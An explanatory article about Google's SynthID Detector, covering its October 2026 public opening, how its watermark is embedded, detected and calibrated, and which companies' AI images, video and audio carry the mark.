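# Google's SynthID Detector: the public tool for identifying AI-generated images, video and audio

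## What Google opened in October 2026

SynthID Detector is a free Google website that checks images, video and audio for SynthID, a hidden watermark that Google and a few other companies add to media when their AI tools make or edit it. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, developed the watermark. Users sign in and upload a file to check it. From May 2025, only selected journalists, media professionals and researchers could use the site, until Google opened it to everyone on 7 October 2026.

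Pushmeet Kohli, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, announced the opening in a short company post, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (2026). *Google's AI content detector now available to the public* (Kitson, 2026) repeats the post's main points. The portal is available worldwide in English and identifies media from Google's AI and from its partners OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow.

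A trade report, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026), gives a different date for the opening, Tuesday, 6 October. Google's date is safer, because Kohli's post is timestamped 14:00 UTC on Wednesday, 7 October, and *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026), which includes answers from a Google representative, appeared within the same minute. Rijo's article is still the most detailed account of the portal's rules, because it goes through the FAQ and the terms of use.

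Rijo quotes a disclaimer on the portal's front page: "This is not a general AI detector." Researchers at Australia's ADM+S Centre had made the same point about the limited version in June 2025. They wrote that the tool finds a watermark, if there is one, but strictly speaking cannot tell AI-generated content from any other kind.

### Three ways to identify AI media

People can use three kinds of technical evidence to judge whether AI made a file: a watermark, Content Credentials, or the output of an AI classifier.

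A watermark is a signal in the content itself. The AI tool, or software working alongside it, slightly alters the pixels of a picture or the sound of a recording in a pattern that people cannot perceive but matching software can read. Because the signal is part of the picture, it stays with every copy, including a screenshot. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for the company's Gemini chatbot app, the mark will usually survive rescaling, recolouring and compression, although many alterations in a row may destroy it. The larger limitation is that the software cannot detect a file from an AI tool that adds no watermark.

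Content Credentials are a signed record attached to a file that can show which device or program produced it, how people edited it afterwards and whether AI was involved. An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), developed the standard. Google's help page compares the record to a digital passport, and ordinary, non-AI media can have one too. A photograph can therefore carry positive evidence of its origin, which a search for an AI watermark can't provide. Each program that edits the file is supposed to sign its own entry, and if someone changes the file without updating the record, checking software reports the credentials as invalid. The record holds much more information than a watermark but is much easier to lose. It is normally stored in the file's metadata, the descriptive information saved with the picture, and a screenshot or careless re-save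 discards it.

An AI classifier is software trained on many AI-made and human-made files to guess from a file's look or sound whether AI made it. It needs no cooperation from the company behind the image generator, so in principle it works on any file. But its answer is an estimate, and AI-generated files are becoming more realistic. *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google DeepMind's paper on its image watermark, predicts that better generators will make it harder to establish a file's origin through detection alone. Human inspection has the same problem. Google still advises Gemini users to look for garbled lettering, malformed hands and teeth, and inconsistent shadows, but newer generators make these mistakes less often.

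SynthID Detector checks only for the SynthID watermark. Two other public checkers, the Gemini app and OpenAI's verification page, also look for Content Credentials, but each detects a narrower set of SynthID watermarks. The comparison below draws on Simons, Google's help page and Constantin's *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (2026).

| Where to check | Media | Whose SynthID marks it reads | Content Credentials |
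|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector | Images, video, audio | Google's and its partners' | No |
| Gemini app | Images, video, audio | Google's only | Yes |
| OpenAI's verification page | Images, audio | OpenAI's only | Yes |

So a picture from ChatGPT can carry a SynthID watermark that the portal detects but Gemini does not. Gemini might still identify the picture through its Content Credentials, if nobody has stripped them. For members of the public who already had Gemini, the portal's wider coverage was the main change in October. Before then, according to a guide for newsrooms from the European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight, the portal was for early testers and journalists working in verification, and everyone else had to ask Gemini.

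### A check from sign-in to result

Users must first sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Simons asked a Google representative about other logins and about checking files without logging in, and the representative repeated that the site accepts only those three kinds of account. The summary of gen-ai.news' *Google’s SynthID AI Detector is Now Freely Available to Everyone* (2026) described the tool as accessible "without a Google account or special access", which is true only in that users can sign in with an Apple or OpenAI account instead.

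Next comes the upload. Rijo lists 20 file formats:

- for images, JPG, JPEG, PNG, BMP, WEBP, AVIF, HEIC, HEIF, TIFF, TIF and GIF;
- for video, MP4, MOV and WEBM;
- for audio, WAV, MP3, OGG, FLAC, AAC and M4A.

The list counts file extensions, so it includes both JPG and JPEG, which are the same format, and both TIF and TIFF, which are also the same. In practice, it covers the files that phones, cameras and messaging apps produce.

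The public site lists images, audio and video, but not text. When Google announced the limited portal, *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) included text among the things a user could submit, with a footnote promising text and video detection in the following weeks. The form journalists later used to apply for access, Google DeepMind's *SynthID Detector onboarding form*, mentions images, audio and video but not text. Google watermarks text from its Gemini models and has released the text-watermarking code for developers who run their own models, but it gives the public no way to check whether its hosted Gemini service wrote a paragraph.

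In the FAQ, Google asks users to upload the highest-quality copy they can find, because heavy compression and editing make detection less accurate. A picture that has been saved and forwarded several times is less suitable for checking than the first posted version, so it helps to find the original first. On the Gemini help page, Google advises people who can only get a screenshot to crop tightly around the picture and to avoid uploading a collage of separate images. This is probably good practice on the portal too.

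Rijo reports that the portal limits the number of checks per day and that its terms forbid bulk checking by software. Gemini has separate limits, which do not apply to the portal. It allows about ten images, ten videos (five minutes in total) and ten audio files (three hours in total) in any 24-hour period. Files may not exceed 100 MB, and a video must be shorter than 90 seconds and an audio file shorter than an hour.

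Because the site bans bulk checks, a reporter can use it to check a single picture, but a social network cannot run every upload through it, and a researcher cannot use it to measure how much of a large collection carries the mark. For businesses, Google is preparing the Content Detection API, which lets a company's own software submit media for checking. InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026) reported in May that Google was previewing it with selected partners, including Shutterstock, Snap and Canva. Google says the API can detect AI content from Google's models and from other popular ones.

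Limits also improve security. Someone with unlimited access to a detector could alter a watermarked file a little at a time and keep checking it until the watermark was no longer detected. Quotas and accounts make this slower and easier to notice. In the onboarding form, Google required testers to link their work email address to a Google account, citing "security reasons for SynthID".

According to Rijo, Google deletes the upload once it has returned the result but keeps a "media signature", a short-lived fingerprint of the file, for 24 hours. In computing, a fingerprint is usually a compact code that software calculates from a file, enough to recognise the same content again but far too little to reconstruct it. Checking confidential material still means sending Google a complete copy from a signed-in account.

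### What the two results mean

The portal returns one of two results. According to Rijo's account of the FAQ, "watermark detected" means that the signal is present and that an AI model that uses SynthID likely generated or edited the file. "Watermark not detected" means that the software did not confidently detect the signal.

The definition of a positive result includes the word "likely" because, as Google concedes in the FAQ, the system can in very rare cases report a watermark in content that never had one. The FAQ gives no rate for these errors, and the documents Rijo examined contain no accuracy figures for the portal.

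A positive result also doesn't show how much AI contributed. Constantin describes a sample result in which Google labels a video of a raccoon eating at a small table as "made or edited with Google AI". That label could apply to a scene generated entirely by AI or to a real photograph from which the owner removed a passer-by with an AI tool, and the portal does not distinguish the two. The sample result includes a warning that the file may have changed since the AI tool was used. The watermark does not record whether someone later cropped the file, added a caption or cut it into other footage.

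Sources differ on whether the portal shows which part of an image carries a watermark. Kohli announced in 2025 that it would highlight the areas of an image most likely to be watermarked, as well as the marked segments of an audio track. In October 2026 Simons wrote, citing earlier statements by Google, that the detector highlights parts of an image or video. But according to the current FAQ, as Rijo reports it, the portal flags watermarked segments only in video and audio, and for images it reports only whether a watermark exists. The FAQ should be the more reliable source because it describes the site that is now open. The portal therefore cannot show a user which part of a suspicious photograph, such as the face or the sky, was made or altered with AI.

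Even for video, the location is approximate, at least in Gemini. Google cautions that when Gemini reports a watermark in one stretch of a video, the watermark may not run through all of that stretch. The results for sound and picture can also differ. PPC Land's explainer on SynthID gives an example in which Gemini finds a watermark in the audio between ten and twenty seconds but none in the images. Such a clip might be real footage with a synthetic voice added.

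"Watermark not detected" is the result that people are more likely to misread. Google states in the FAQ that this result does not entirely rule out AI generation or manipulation, and gives two explanations for why a synthetic file might receive it. The file may come from a model without SynthID, either because the model's maker is not a partner or because the file was made before the maker adopted the watermark. Heavy modification may also have degraded the signal. Google's wording understates the limitation, since a fabricated image from a generator that never adds the watermark will get the same result as an unedited photograph.

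Google's wording is less careful on the Gemini help page than in the portal's FAQ. On the help page, Google explains that a missing watermark means Google AI did not create or edit the image or video, although another company's AI might have. Further down, Google acknowledges that enough alterations can make the watermark undetectable, so the two statements cannot both be strictly true.

The portal's two results are a simplification. An early SynthID page from Google DeepMind describes an image checker with three confidence levels. Gemini still has a middle category for when it is unclear whether Google's AI was involved. The help page says this commonly happens when a picture is too plain or abstract to hold a watermark, or when an edit is too small to leave a detectable one. The portal returns "not detected" for anything short of a confident signal, so a borderline file presumably gets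 the same label as one with no trace of a watermark.

Google warns in the FAQ that no signal is completely robust and advises users to gather more than one piece of evidence before deciding.

### How the portal reached the public

Google released a checker that anyone can use about three years after the first watermark, and most of the steps in between let more people run checks.

- **August 2023.** Google DeepMind announced SynthID on the 29th as a trial version for some business customers of its image generator, Imagen, according to PPC Land's explainer. It extended the watermark to text and video in May 2024.
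- **May 2025.** Google announced the portal on the 20th and opened a waitlist for journalists, media professionals and researchers.
- **Late 2025.** Google brought image checks to the Gemini app, as it announced in Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. Video checks followed in December.
- **2026.** Google added checks to Search and to its Chrome browser.
- **7 October 2026.** Google opened the portal to the public.

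The onboarding form for the limited release required applicants to be working journalists or verification professionals and to apply from a corporate email address. Google warned that legal reasons might prevent it from supporting institutions in some places, and it aimed to answer successful applicants within a few weeks. It directed everyone else to Gemini. On its current page, *Google SynthID*, Google DeepMind presents the public opening as the result of testing and feedback from the limited release.

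People were already often checking content in other Google products when the portal launched. Rijo reports that Google had counted 50 million verifications in the Gemini app by May 2026, and Kohli wrote in his October post that Search, Gemini and Chrome together received more than a million verification requests a day. Neither figure includes checks made through the portal.

Google revised the detector within two weeks, after an investigation by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, which reported the update on 21 October (Full Fact, 2026). The charity had found five images shared by politicians that the detector labelled as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not.

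## How the watermark is put in and read

A neural network called the encoder adds the watermark to an image by changing its pixels very slightly. A second network, the decoder, later processes the image and produces a single score, which is high when the watermark seems to be present. If the score passes a set threshold, the portal reports a watermark; otherwise, it reports that it didn't detect one. Google DeepMind trained the two networks together on images that its software had cropped, compressed or otherwise altered, so that the decoder can still recognise the encoder's changes after people have edited an image.

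Most of what outsiders know about this design comes from *SynthID-Image*, a paper Google DeepMind published in October 2025. *SynthID-Image* explains the training objective, the tests and the researchers' choices. It omits the network structure, the training images and the threshold Google uses in its products, so readers can follow the method but don't have enough detail to rebuild the detector.

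### Marking a finished picture

Researchers watermark images in two ways. Some methods alter the generating process, for example by shaping the random noise from which an image generator starts, so that software can later work back to that noise. Others change the pixels of the finished image. SynthID uses this second approach, called "post-hoc", and its encoder needs no information about the model that made the image.

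The stated reasons for using a separate encoder are mainly practical. Google runs many image models and keeps replacing them. If each model had its own watermark, Google would have to run a growing set of detectors on every file. A single encoder can serve all the models, and engineers can correct it, update it or switch it off without changing a generator. Another company can also use the watermark without giving Google access to its model.

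Adding a watermark to a finished image slightly reduces its quality, because the encoder has to change the picture. Some methods that add the watermark during generation avoid this loss, at least mathematically, but they can make a model's pictures less varied. Marking a finished image also makes the user wait longer. Reading the watermark can be quicker, however, because the decoder does not have to reconstruct the generator's starting noise.

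A person checking a file normally doesn't have the original picture or the prompt that produced it, so the decoder has to separate a tiny alteration from everything else in the picture.

### How software can detect a pattern too faint to see

A simple calculation shows why this is possible. It illustrates the general principle and is not SynthID's own algorithm.

For example, a greyscale picture might have 400 by 400 pixels (160,000 in all), each with a brightness level from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A computer picks +1 or −1 at random for each pixel and stores the list as a secret pattern. To watermark the picture, it adds the pattern to the pixels' brightness levels, making about half of them one level brighter and the rest one level darker. People cannot see a change of one level in 255. The pattern cannot be detected from any single pixel either, because brightness varies far more than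 that across the picture, say with a standard deviation of 40 levels.

To check a picture, the computer subtracts the average brightness from each pixel, multiplies the result by that pixel's +1 or −1 in the pattern, and averages the products to get a score. The pattern is unrelated to the picture's content, so in an unwatermarked picture the positive and negative products almost cancel and the score is close to 0. In a watermarked picture, the pattern has been added to the content, so each pixel contributes an extra 1 (+1 × +1 or −1 × −1) and the score is close to 1.

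The content never cancels perfectly. The typical error that remains is 40 divided by the square root of the number of pixels, so it shrinks as the picture gets larger:

| Pixels used | Typical error in the score | Shift from the watermark | Shift divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 160,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

With all 160,000 pixels, a threshold of 0.5 is five standard deviations from both 0 and 1. The computer would wrongly report a watermark in about one in 3.5 million unwatermarked pictures, and would miss a watermark just as rarely.

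This simple method has two serious weaknesses. If someone crops a single row of pixels from the top, the picture and the pattern no longer line up, and the score falls to about 0. A slight rotation or resizing has the same effect. The pattern is also easy to extract if every picture carries the same one. Someone could average 10,000 watermarked pictures pixel by pixel, which would cancel out most of the content, leaving a typical error of about 0.4, while the pattern stayed at full strength. They could then subtract the pattern from AI pictures or add it to real photographs.

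### Training against edits

DeepMind deals with the alignment problem through training. Software passes a picture through the encoder, applies a randomly chosen edit to the watermarked version and to an unwatermarked one, and gives both to the decoder. It then adjusts the two networks so that the decoder gives the watermarked version a higher score and the unwatermarked version a lower one. Over many rounds, the encoder learns to make changes that survive editing, and the decoder learns to recognise them in their edited form. The researchers write the goal as follows:

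minimise E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is the picture, f the encoder, τ the edit and g the decoder. The penalty ℓ is large when the decoder gives the wrong answer, where +1 means "watermarked" and −1 means "not watermarked". E is the average over many pictures and edits. The condition on the right keeps the visible difference d between the original and the watermarked picture below a limit, ε. Gowal and Kohli (2023) had already described two jointly trained models when they announced the first version in *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID*. They added that training visually aligns the watermark with the picture's content.

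For testing, the DeepMind researchers compiled 30 common edits that anyone can make on a phone or in a social media app, including crops, rotations, flips, colour filters, compression, noise and overlaid text. People judged how strong each edit could be before it ruined the picture or changed its meaning, and the researchers tested only up to that point. They criticise earlier tests for leaving out simple changes such as flips and for trying each edit at only one strength. These gaps matter because a neural network can handle one kind of edit but fail on another, or handle a 90-degree rotation but fail on a rotation of a few degrees.

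The formula requires good average performance over random edits, whereas an attacker would look for the edit that works best against the decoder. Engineers can train a network on such worst cases, which is called adversarial training, but the researchers describe the problem as largely unsolved. They aimed to make the watermark resist attackers with limited information and computing power.

DeepMind had earlier tried a harsher form of training. In *Towards transformation-resilient provenance detection of digital media*, Hayes, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) trained a detector on the most damaging of several sampled edits at each step. Their system watermarked a picture without an encoder network, by changing the pixels in five small steps, each in the direction that raised the detector's score. No pixel moved more than 5 or 10 levels out of 255. The DeepMind team cites this work in *SynthID-Image*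 among the designs it followed, but Google has not said how much of it the current system uses.

### Why improving one property costs another

A stronger watermark is easier to detect after editing but also easier to notice. In the worked example, doubling the pattern to two brightness levels would double its effect on the score, so the computer could detect it equally well from a quarter of the pixels. But the picture would look slightly grainier.

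Hayes and colleagues measured this conflict in recordings of speech. A watermark limited to 0.04% of the recording's full range was almost inaudible. At 0.48%, listeners could hear a faint background noise, but the detector still found the watermark after pitch shifts about three times as large and after uniform noise about five times as strong. The detector found either version when the researchers silenced 78% of a clip, so the extra strength did not help against that edit. In a test with 2,000 listeners, recordings with the weaker watermark averaged 4.53 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.60 for unwatermarked ones.

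StegaStamp, an older image watermark that other researchers released publicly, sacrifices more image quality for robustness than SynthID does. In DeepMind's comparison, it held up extremely well against noise and compression, but human raters noticed more flaws in its images than in those of any other method.

A watermark's invisibility is hard to measure. Software can calculate how much two pictures differ, but the DeepMind researchers found that such measures miss small, obvious defects. For quick checks during development, team members tried to pick the watermarked picture from a pair. The target was a success rate within ten percentage points of 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The test was demanding because the team could zoom in and had learned what its watermarks looked like.

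DeepMind had outside raters look at one picture at a time, as ordinary users do, and report any visible flaws. For each watermarking method, it collected 5,000 ratings of watermarked pictures and 5,000 of unwatermarked ones, based on 1,000 pictures from Google's Imagen model. It calls a watermark invisible if the two groups show no statistically significant difference in flaws. A study of this size could miss a difference of about one percentage point, so an "invisible" watermark may still add visible flaws, but only rarely.

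Flat-coloured logos, smooth gradients and pixel art have hardly any texture to hide the changes a watermark makes, so the watermark becomes either visible or fragile. The researchers point out that the operator can leave nearly uniform pictures unmarked, which allows a better balance between invisibility and robustness in all the others. However, some AI images then carry no watermark.

DeepMind wants the encoder to add less than 10% to the time a model takes to generate an image. The decoder's speed matters even more, because the researchers expect platforms and search engines to check far more files than AI tools create. A higher resolution would make the watermark less visible at the same strength, but the need for speed determined the resolution. One possible compromise is to run a fast, less robust decoder first and then a slower one.

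### The hidden message and SynthID-O

SynthID can also carry a short hidden message, called the payload, that can record which model or company produced a picture. Every extra bit, a 0 or a 1, has to fit into the same faint signal and survive the same edits. A longer message is harder to recover because the decoder must read every bit correctly. If it read each bit correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would recover a 136-bit message about 25% of the time. At 99.9% per bit, it would recover the message about 87% of the time. Repeating information in the payload helps to correct errors but leaves fewer bits for the message.

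DeepMind therefore separates the two tasks. One output of the decoder scores whether a watermark is present, and others read the payload bits, so the software can report a watermark even if editing has damaged the payload. In DeepMind's tests, using the separate score also detected slightly more watermarks than counting matching payload bits. The portal's sample result, "made or edited with Google AI", suggests that the software can tell Google's watermarks from its partners'. It probably does this by reading the payload, though Google has not confirmed this.

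SynthID-O is the version of the image watermark that DeepMind offers to outside companies through partnerships. It fits a 136-bit message into a 512 by 512 pixel picture, about one bit for every 1,900 pixels. The other systems DeepMind compared it with carry between 32 and 256 bits. All the detection rates in DeepMind's paper are for SynthID-O, and DeepMind gives no separate figures for the version used on Google's own images.

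A partner version also faces a greater security risk because, depending on the arrangement, an outside company may hold both the original picture and the watermarked copy. Subtracting one from the other reveals exactly what the encoder changed, which greatly helps anyone trying to remove or copy the watermark. When Google watermarks its own output, it can keep the originals to itself. The researchers therefore treat the encoder and decoder as separate components and allow for different SynthID models in different settings.

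### Sound and video

Google has published no technical paper on its audio or video watermarks comparable to its paper on the image watermark. It has described them only in announcements and product pages, which explain the main steps but give no network design or error rates.

Google DeepMind's *Transforming the future of music creation* (2023) introduced the audio watermarking method for Lyria, the company's music generator. Software turns the sound wave into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment. It adds the watermark to the chart and then converts the chart back into sound. According to Google DeepMind's *SynthID*, an undated product page, the conversion step uses "audio properties" to keep the watermark inaudible, but the company does not specify which. Audio engineers often rely on masking, the tendency of a loud sound to hide a quieter one at a nearby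 frequency, and Google may do the same.

Google designed the audio watermark to survive added noise, MP3 compression and changes in speed. The software can look for it at different points in a track, which lets the portal flag individual segments.

The 2020 speech experiment by Hayes and colleagues supplies some of the missing detail, although it describes a different system. They gave their detector spectrograms of spoken clips lasting one to ten seconds, with the frequencies spaced roughly as people hear them. They added the watermark directly to the sound wave, whereas the Lyria method adds it to the spectrogram. Their results show that a trained detector can find a nearly inaudible signal in speech, but they don't measure how well Google's current product works.

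Video watermarking is closer to the image method. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) describes treating a video as a series of still pictures and embedding a watermark in the pixels of every frame. A short clip from a longer video should therefore still contain watermarked frames, and Google DeepMind says the watermark can also survive changes of frame rate. The encoder can process early frames while the generator is still producing later ones, so watermarking adds less delay than it does for a single image. The soundtrack can have its own watermark, which the software reads separately.

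Google has not explained how the decoder combines the scores from different frames, or how many frames must pass before it flags a segment. These details could change its accuracy considerably. Extra frames may add less evidence than extra pixels did in the worked example, because neighbouring frames often show almost the same scene. If they also carry the same pattern, the errors repeat and averaging removes very little of them. Video compression adds another difficulty because it discards fine detail and stores many frames as changes from others. Good results on still images therefore do not guarantee equally good results on video.

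### Choosing the threshold

Once editing has weakened a watermark, the scores of watermarked and unwatermarked files overlap, and no threshold separates them completely. The worked example can show the effect. Suppose that only a patch of 100 by 100 pixels remains and that the computer has lined it up correctly with the pattern. Unwatermarked patches now score around 0 and watermarked ones around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in both groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, the error rates are:

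| Threshold | Unwatermarked patches wrongly flagged | Watermarks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| 0.75 | 3.0% | 26.6% |
| 1.00 | 0.6% | 50.0% |
| 1.25 | 0.09% | 73.4% |

With a higher threshold, the detector wrongly labels fewer genuine photographs but misses more AI images. A better encoder or decoder can reduce both kinds of error by moving the two groups of scores further apart. A service that checks huge numbers of files needs a very low false positive rate, since even 1% would mean ten million wrong labels in every billion unwatermarked files.

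DeepMind sets the threshold after training. The researchers compare each new score with the scores of real pictures that the networks did not see in training, and do not assume that scores follow a bell curve. Suppose they use 9,999 unwatermarked pictures for this calibration and four of them score at least as high as the new file. The file's p-value is then (4 + 1) ÷ (9,999 + 1), or 0.0005. If the operator accepts a false positive rate of 0.1%, the software reports a watermark, because 0.0005 is below 0.001. If 30 pictures had scored at least as high, the p-value would be 0.0031 and the software would not report one.

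This procedure keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level, as long as the unwatermarked files people upload resemble the calibration pictures. If an unfamiliar kind of image breaks that condition, the operator can add new examples to the calibration set without retraining either network. The threshold must also be the same for every file, since the software has no information about which edits a picture has been through. The researchers argue that some earlier studies made their watermarks look more robust than they were by choosing a different threshold for each type of edit.

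With a second calibration set, made up of watermarked pictures, the software can test whether a score is too high for an unwatermarked picture or too low for a watermarked one, and give no verdict if neither is clear. The first image checker had a middle result for the same purpose, which Gowal and Kohli labelled "possibly detected".

Searching a recording segment by segment also raises the chance of a false positive. If software tested 100 independent segments of an unwatermarked recording, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 9.5%. A detector can reduce this risk by setting a higher threshold for each segment or by requiring several neighbouring segments to pass. Google has not said how SynthID Detector handles this.

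### Why Google keeps the decoder on its own servers

Anyone with a private copy of the decoder could make unlimited attempts to remove a watermark, using an exact score to guide each change. They could also alter a genuine photograph to raise its score until the software labelled it as AI-made. With the 2020 system, anyone who had the detector could watermark any picture, because the system normally added a watermark by changing a picture until the detector responded.

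The decoder is much harder to exploit on Google's servers, because portal users never see the score and face daily limits. An attacker can still train a substitute decoder and look for changes that fool both, so the DeepMind researchers do not promise perfect security. They aim to make attacks without access to the networks too expensive to carry out on a large scale. Secrecy about the method is part of the defence. The cryptocurrency news site CoinGeek quoted Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, as warning that the more the company reveals, the easier it becomes for hackers to get around the watermark.

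DeepMind also tries to stop people from extracting a watermark pattern and reusing it on other pictures. According to *SynthID-Image*, the encoder makes the watermark depend on the picture, and training penalises watermarks that still work when copied onto a different one. Some evidence suggests this protection is incomplete. PPC Land reports that in March 2026 Alosh Denny, working independently of Google, described fixed frequencies shared by about 123,000 Gemini images. This would mean that part of the pattern repeats, but the claim rests on Denny's own measurements.

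Central control also makes the decoder easier to repair, because Google can replace it at any time for everyone who uses the portal. Google cannot update the watermarks in pictures that people have already downloaded and shared, so future decoders must recognise the output of every earlier encoder, even if attackers find weaknesses in it.

The disadvantage is that outside researchers cannot examine the decoder directly. In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025), Fairoze and colleagues, three of whom also worked on SynthID-Image, describe a possible cryptographic alternative, a watermark that anyone could check but only the owner of a secret key could create. Software would reduce the picture to a compact numerical summary that stays nearly the same under ordinary edits, sign the summary with the secret key, and hide the summary and signature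 in the picture. A checker would verify the signature with a public key and compare the hidden summary with a new one calculated from the picture.

The scheme is secure only if attackers cannot produce a different picture with a matching summary, and current methods of summarising pictures do not prevent this. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, a 2026 paper mainly about text, describes the scheme as possible in principle but intractable in practice until those summaries become more robust. DeepMind's researchers still list public checking as a goal for future versions of SynthID.

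## Which AI media carry the watermark

The decoder can only find a watermark that software has added, so the portal's usefulness depends on coverage, the share of AI-made or AI-edited files in circulation that received a SynthID watermark. No one can currently calculate that share, because nobody knows how many AI files are unmarked. Companies do disclose which of their products add the watermark and, in most cases, when they started adding it.

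| Company | What it marks | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Images, video and audio from its own models; AI edits in Google Photos | Images and music 2023, video 2024, Photos edits February 2025 |
| Nvidia | Video from its Cosmos models | May 2025, for a preview version |
| OpenAI | Images; audio | 19 May 2026; 31 July 2026 |
| Kakao | AI content, products unspecified | Announced May 2026 |
| ElevenLabs | AI content, products unspecified | Announced May 2026 |
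| Apple | Images from two tools; photos edited with three others | Late October 2026 |

### Google, Nvidia, Kakao and ElevenLabs

Constantin notes that Google marks media from Gemini, Imagen, Veo (its video generator) and Lyria, the four model families it named when it launched the limited portal. According to PPC Land, Google also watermarks any image or video that businesses generate in its advertising tools, AI clips in its video editor Google Vids, and the synthetic speech from its live translation model.

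Google extended the watermark to edited photographs in February 2025. Digital Camera World's *Google Photos now watermarks all AI-generated content using SynthID* reported that the Photos app would mark pictures changed with AI tools such as Magic Editor. But Weatherbed reported in *Google is adding AI watermarks to photos manipulated by Magic Editor* that Google conceded some AI edits may be "too small" for SynthID to detect. Small edits can still matter a great deal, since changing one digit on a photographed receipt may change what the picture appears to prove.

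Nvidia was the first outside company to adopt SynthID. In May 2025, ITdaily's *Google launches SynthID detector for recognizing AI-generated content* reported that videos from a preview of Nvidia's Cosmos would carry the watermark automatically. A year later, *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia* reported that the Cosmos models had yet to use it. Perhaps Nvidia began with the preview and planned to cover the whole Cosmos family later. Cosmos mainly produces simulated scenes for training robots and vehicles, so it probably accounts for few of the clips that people want to check.

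According to the same May 2026 report, Kakao, the South Korean company behind the messaging app KakaoTalk, and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, would also begin adding SynthID to their AI content. The report gave no further details. The portal now detects Kakao's watermarks, but Google DeepMind doesn't name ElevenLabs in its list of the portal's partners. It introduces that list with "including", so the list may be incomplete. Until Google or ElevenLabs confirms support, it is unclear whether the portal can identify an ElevenLabs voice.

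### OpenAI

OpenAI adopted SynthID on 19 May 2026, starting with images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. It had been attaching Content Credentials to images since 2024. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company added the watermark to preserve a signal when the credentials do not survive. OpenAI extended SynthID to supported audio on 31 July.

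OpenAI's help page lists provenance signals for images and audio, but not for video. OpenAI has put visible watermarks and Content Credentials on videos from Sora, its video generator, but SynthID Detector does not read either. EBU Spotlight (2026) describes journalists checking screenshots from OpenAI videos as a workaround. A positive result might be useful, but a negative one is very weak evidence that a video did not come from OpenAI, because the company has not promised a watermark in those frames.

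Even for images and audio, OpenAI covers only what it calls "supported" output, and it warns that coverage can vary by product, model, file type, creation date and how the file was exported. The sample response in *Content provenance*, OpenAI's guide for developers, shows an image dated 27 July 2026 with trusted OpenAI credentials but no detected SynthID watermark. The sample is only an illustration, but developers evidently have to allow for that combination even in images made after OpenAI adopted SynthID.

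### Apple's support has arrived

Apple announced its plans on 8 June 2026, four months before Google listed the company as coming "soon". Pictures from Image Playground, Apple's image generator, and photos adjusted with Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, would automatically include a hidden SynthID watermark (Apple, 2026). The features were due with the autumn's new operating systems, but the watermark came slightly later, in version 27.2. *iOS 27.2 just upgraded Apple Photos in two ways, here’s what’s new* (Christoffel, 2026) dates the iPhone release to the week of 26 October. *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images on iPhone* (Chawake, 2026) reported the addition on 27 October.

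Apple published the details on a support page on 5 November. According to IT之家's *肉眼不可见* (2026), a Chinese report on that page, five tools add the watermark:

- Image Playground and Image Wand, which generate pictures;
- Clean Up, which removes unwanted objects from a photo;
- Extend, which fills in new scenery beyond a photo's edges;
- Spatial Reframing, which shifts the apparent position of the camera.

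The last three edit real photographs. Someone who removes a litter bin from a beach photo now gets a file that the portal can identify as AI-edited, although almost everything in it came from a camera. Apple's adoption will therefore put the watermark on many mostly genuine pictures.

KBY Technologies' *iOS 27.2 Invisible AI Watermark in Photos* reports that Apple adds the watermark to an older image only when its owner edits it again with one of the five tools, and does not add it to unedited camera photos. People who haven't installed iOS 27.2 can presumably still make unmarked edits.

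Apple is the only confirmed addition since the portal opened. It directs users to synthid.com to check a picture, which is good evidence that the portal now reads Apple's watermark. KBY Technologies also describes a Macworld writer's successful check of a photo edited with Spatial Reframing. Google DeepMind's product page still lists Apple's support as coming "soon", but the page appears to be out of date.

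KBY Technologies writes that the detector answers "cannot verify" for a ChatGPT picture. This conflicts with Google's partner list and OpenAI's account, although it would be true of a picture made before 19 May. IT之家 connects SynthID with a second Apple feature, which lets owners of the iPhone 18 Pro prove that a photo is genuine. Apple's camera labels the image data at pixel level, and a cloud service then turns the data into a picture that can't be altered. It is unclear how a watermark that signals AI use would fit into that process, so the connection needs confirmation from Apple.

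### What each checker reads now

SynthID Detector still has the widest reach, and the division between the three public checkers has hardly changed since October. Google DeepMind still presents the checks in Gemini, Search and Chrome as a way to find out whether Google's AI made or edited something. Simons reported the same restriction for Gemini when the portal opened.

OpenAI said in May that it hoped to support checks of content from different companies in the following months. Its verification page still checks only the company's own output, but it now accepts PDFs as well as images and audio. The portal does not accept PDFs. Developers can run OpenAI's image and audio checks from their own software, with a limit of 60 seconds per recording.

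The table shows the practical differences using particular files. Its entries are for files that reach the checker unaltered and were made by software that added the signals as described.

| File | SynthID Detector | Gemini's SynthID check | OpenAI's page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture from Imagen, 2026 | Detects | Detects | Does not detect |
| ChatGPT picture, June 2026 | Detects | Does not detect | Detects |
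| ChatGPT picture, January 2026 | Does not detect | Does not detect | May detect Content Credentials |
| iPhone photo edited with Clean Up in version 27.2 | Detects | Probably does not detect | Does not detect |
| Picture from Meta's image generator | Does not detect | Does not detect | Does not detect |

### Why 180 billion marked files do not give a percentage

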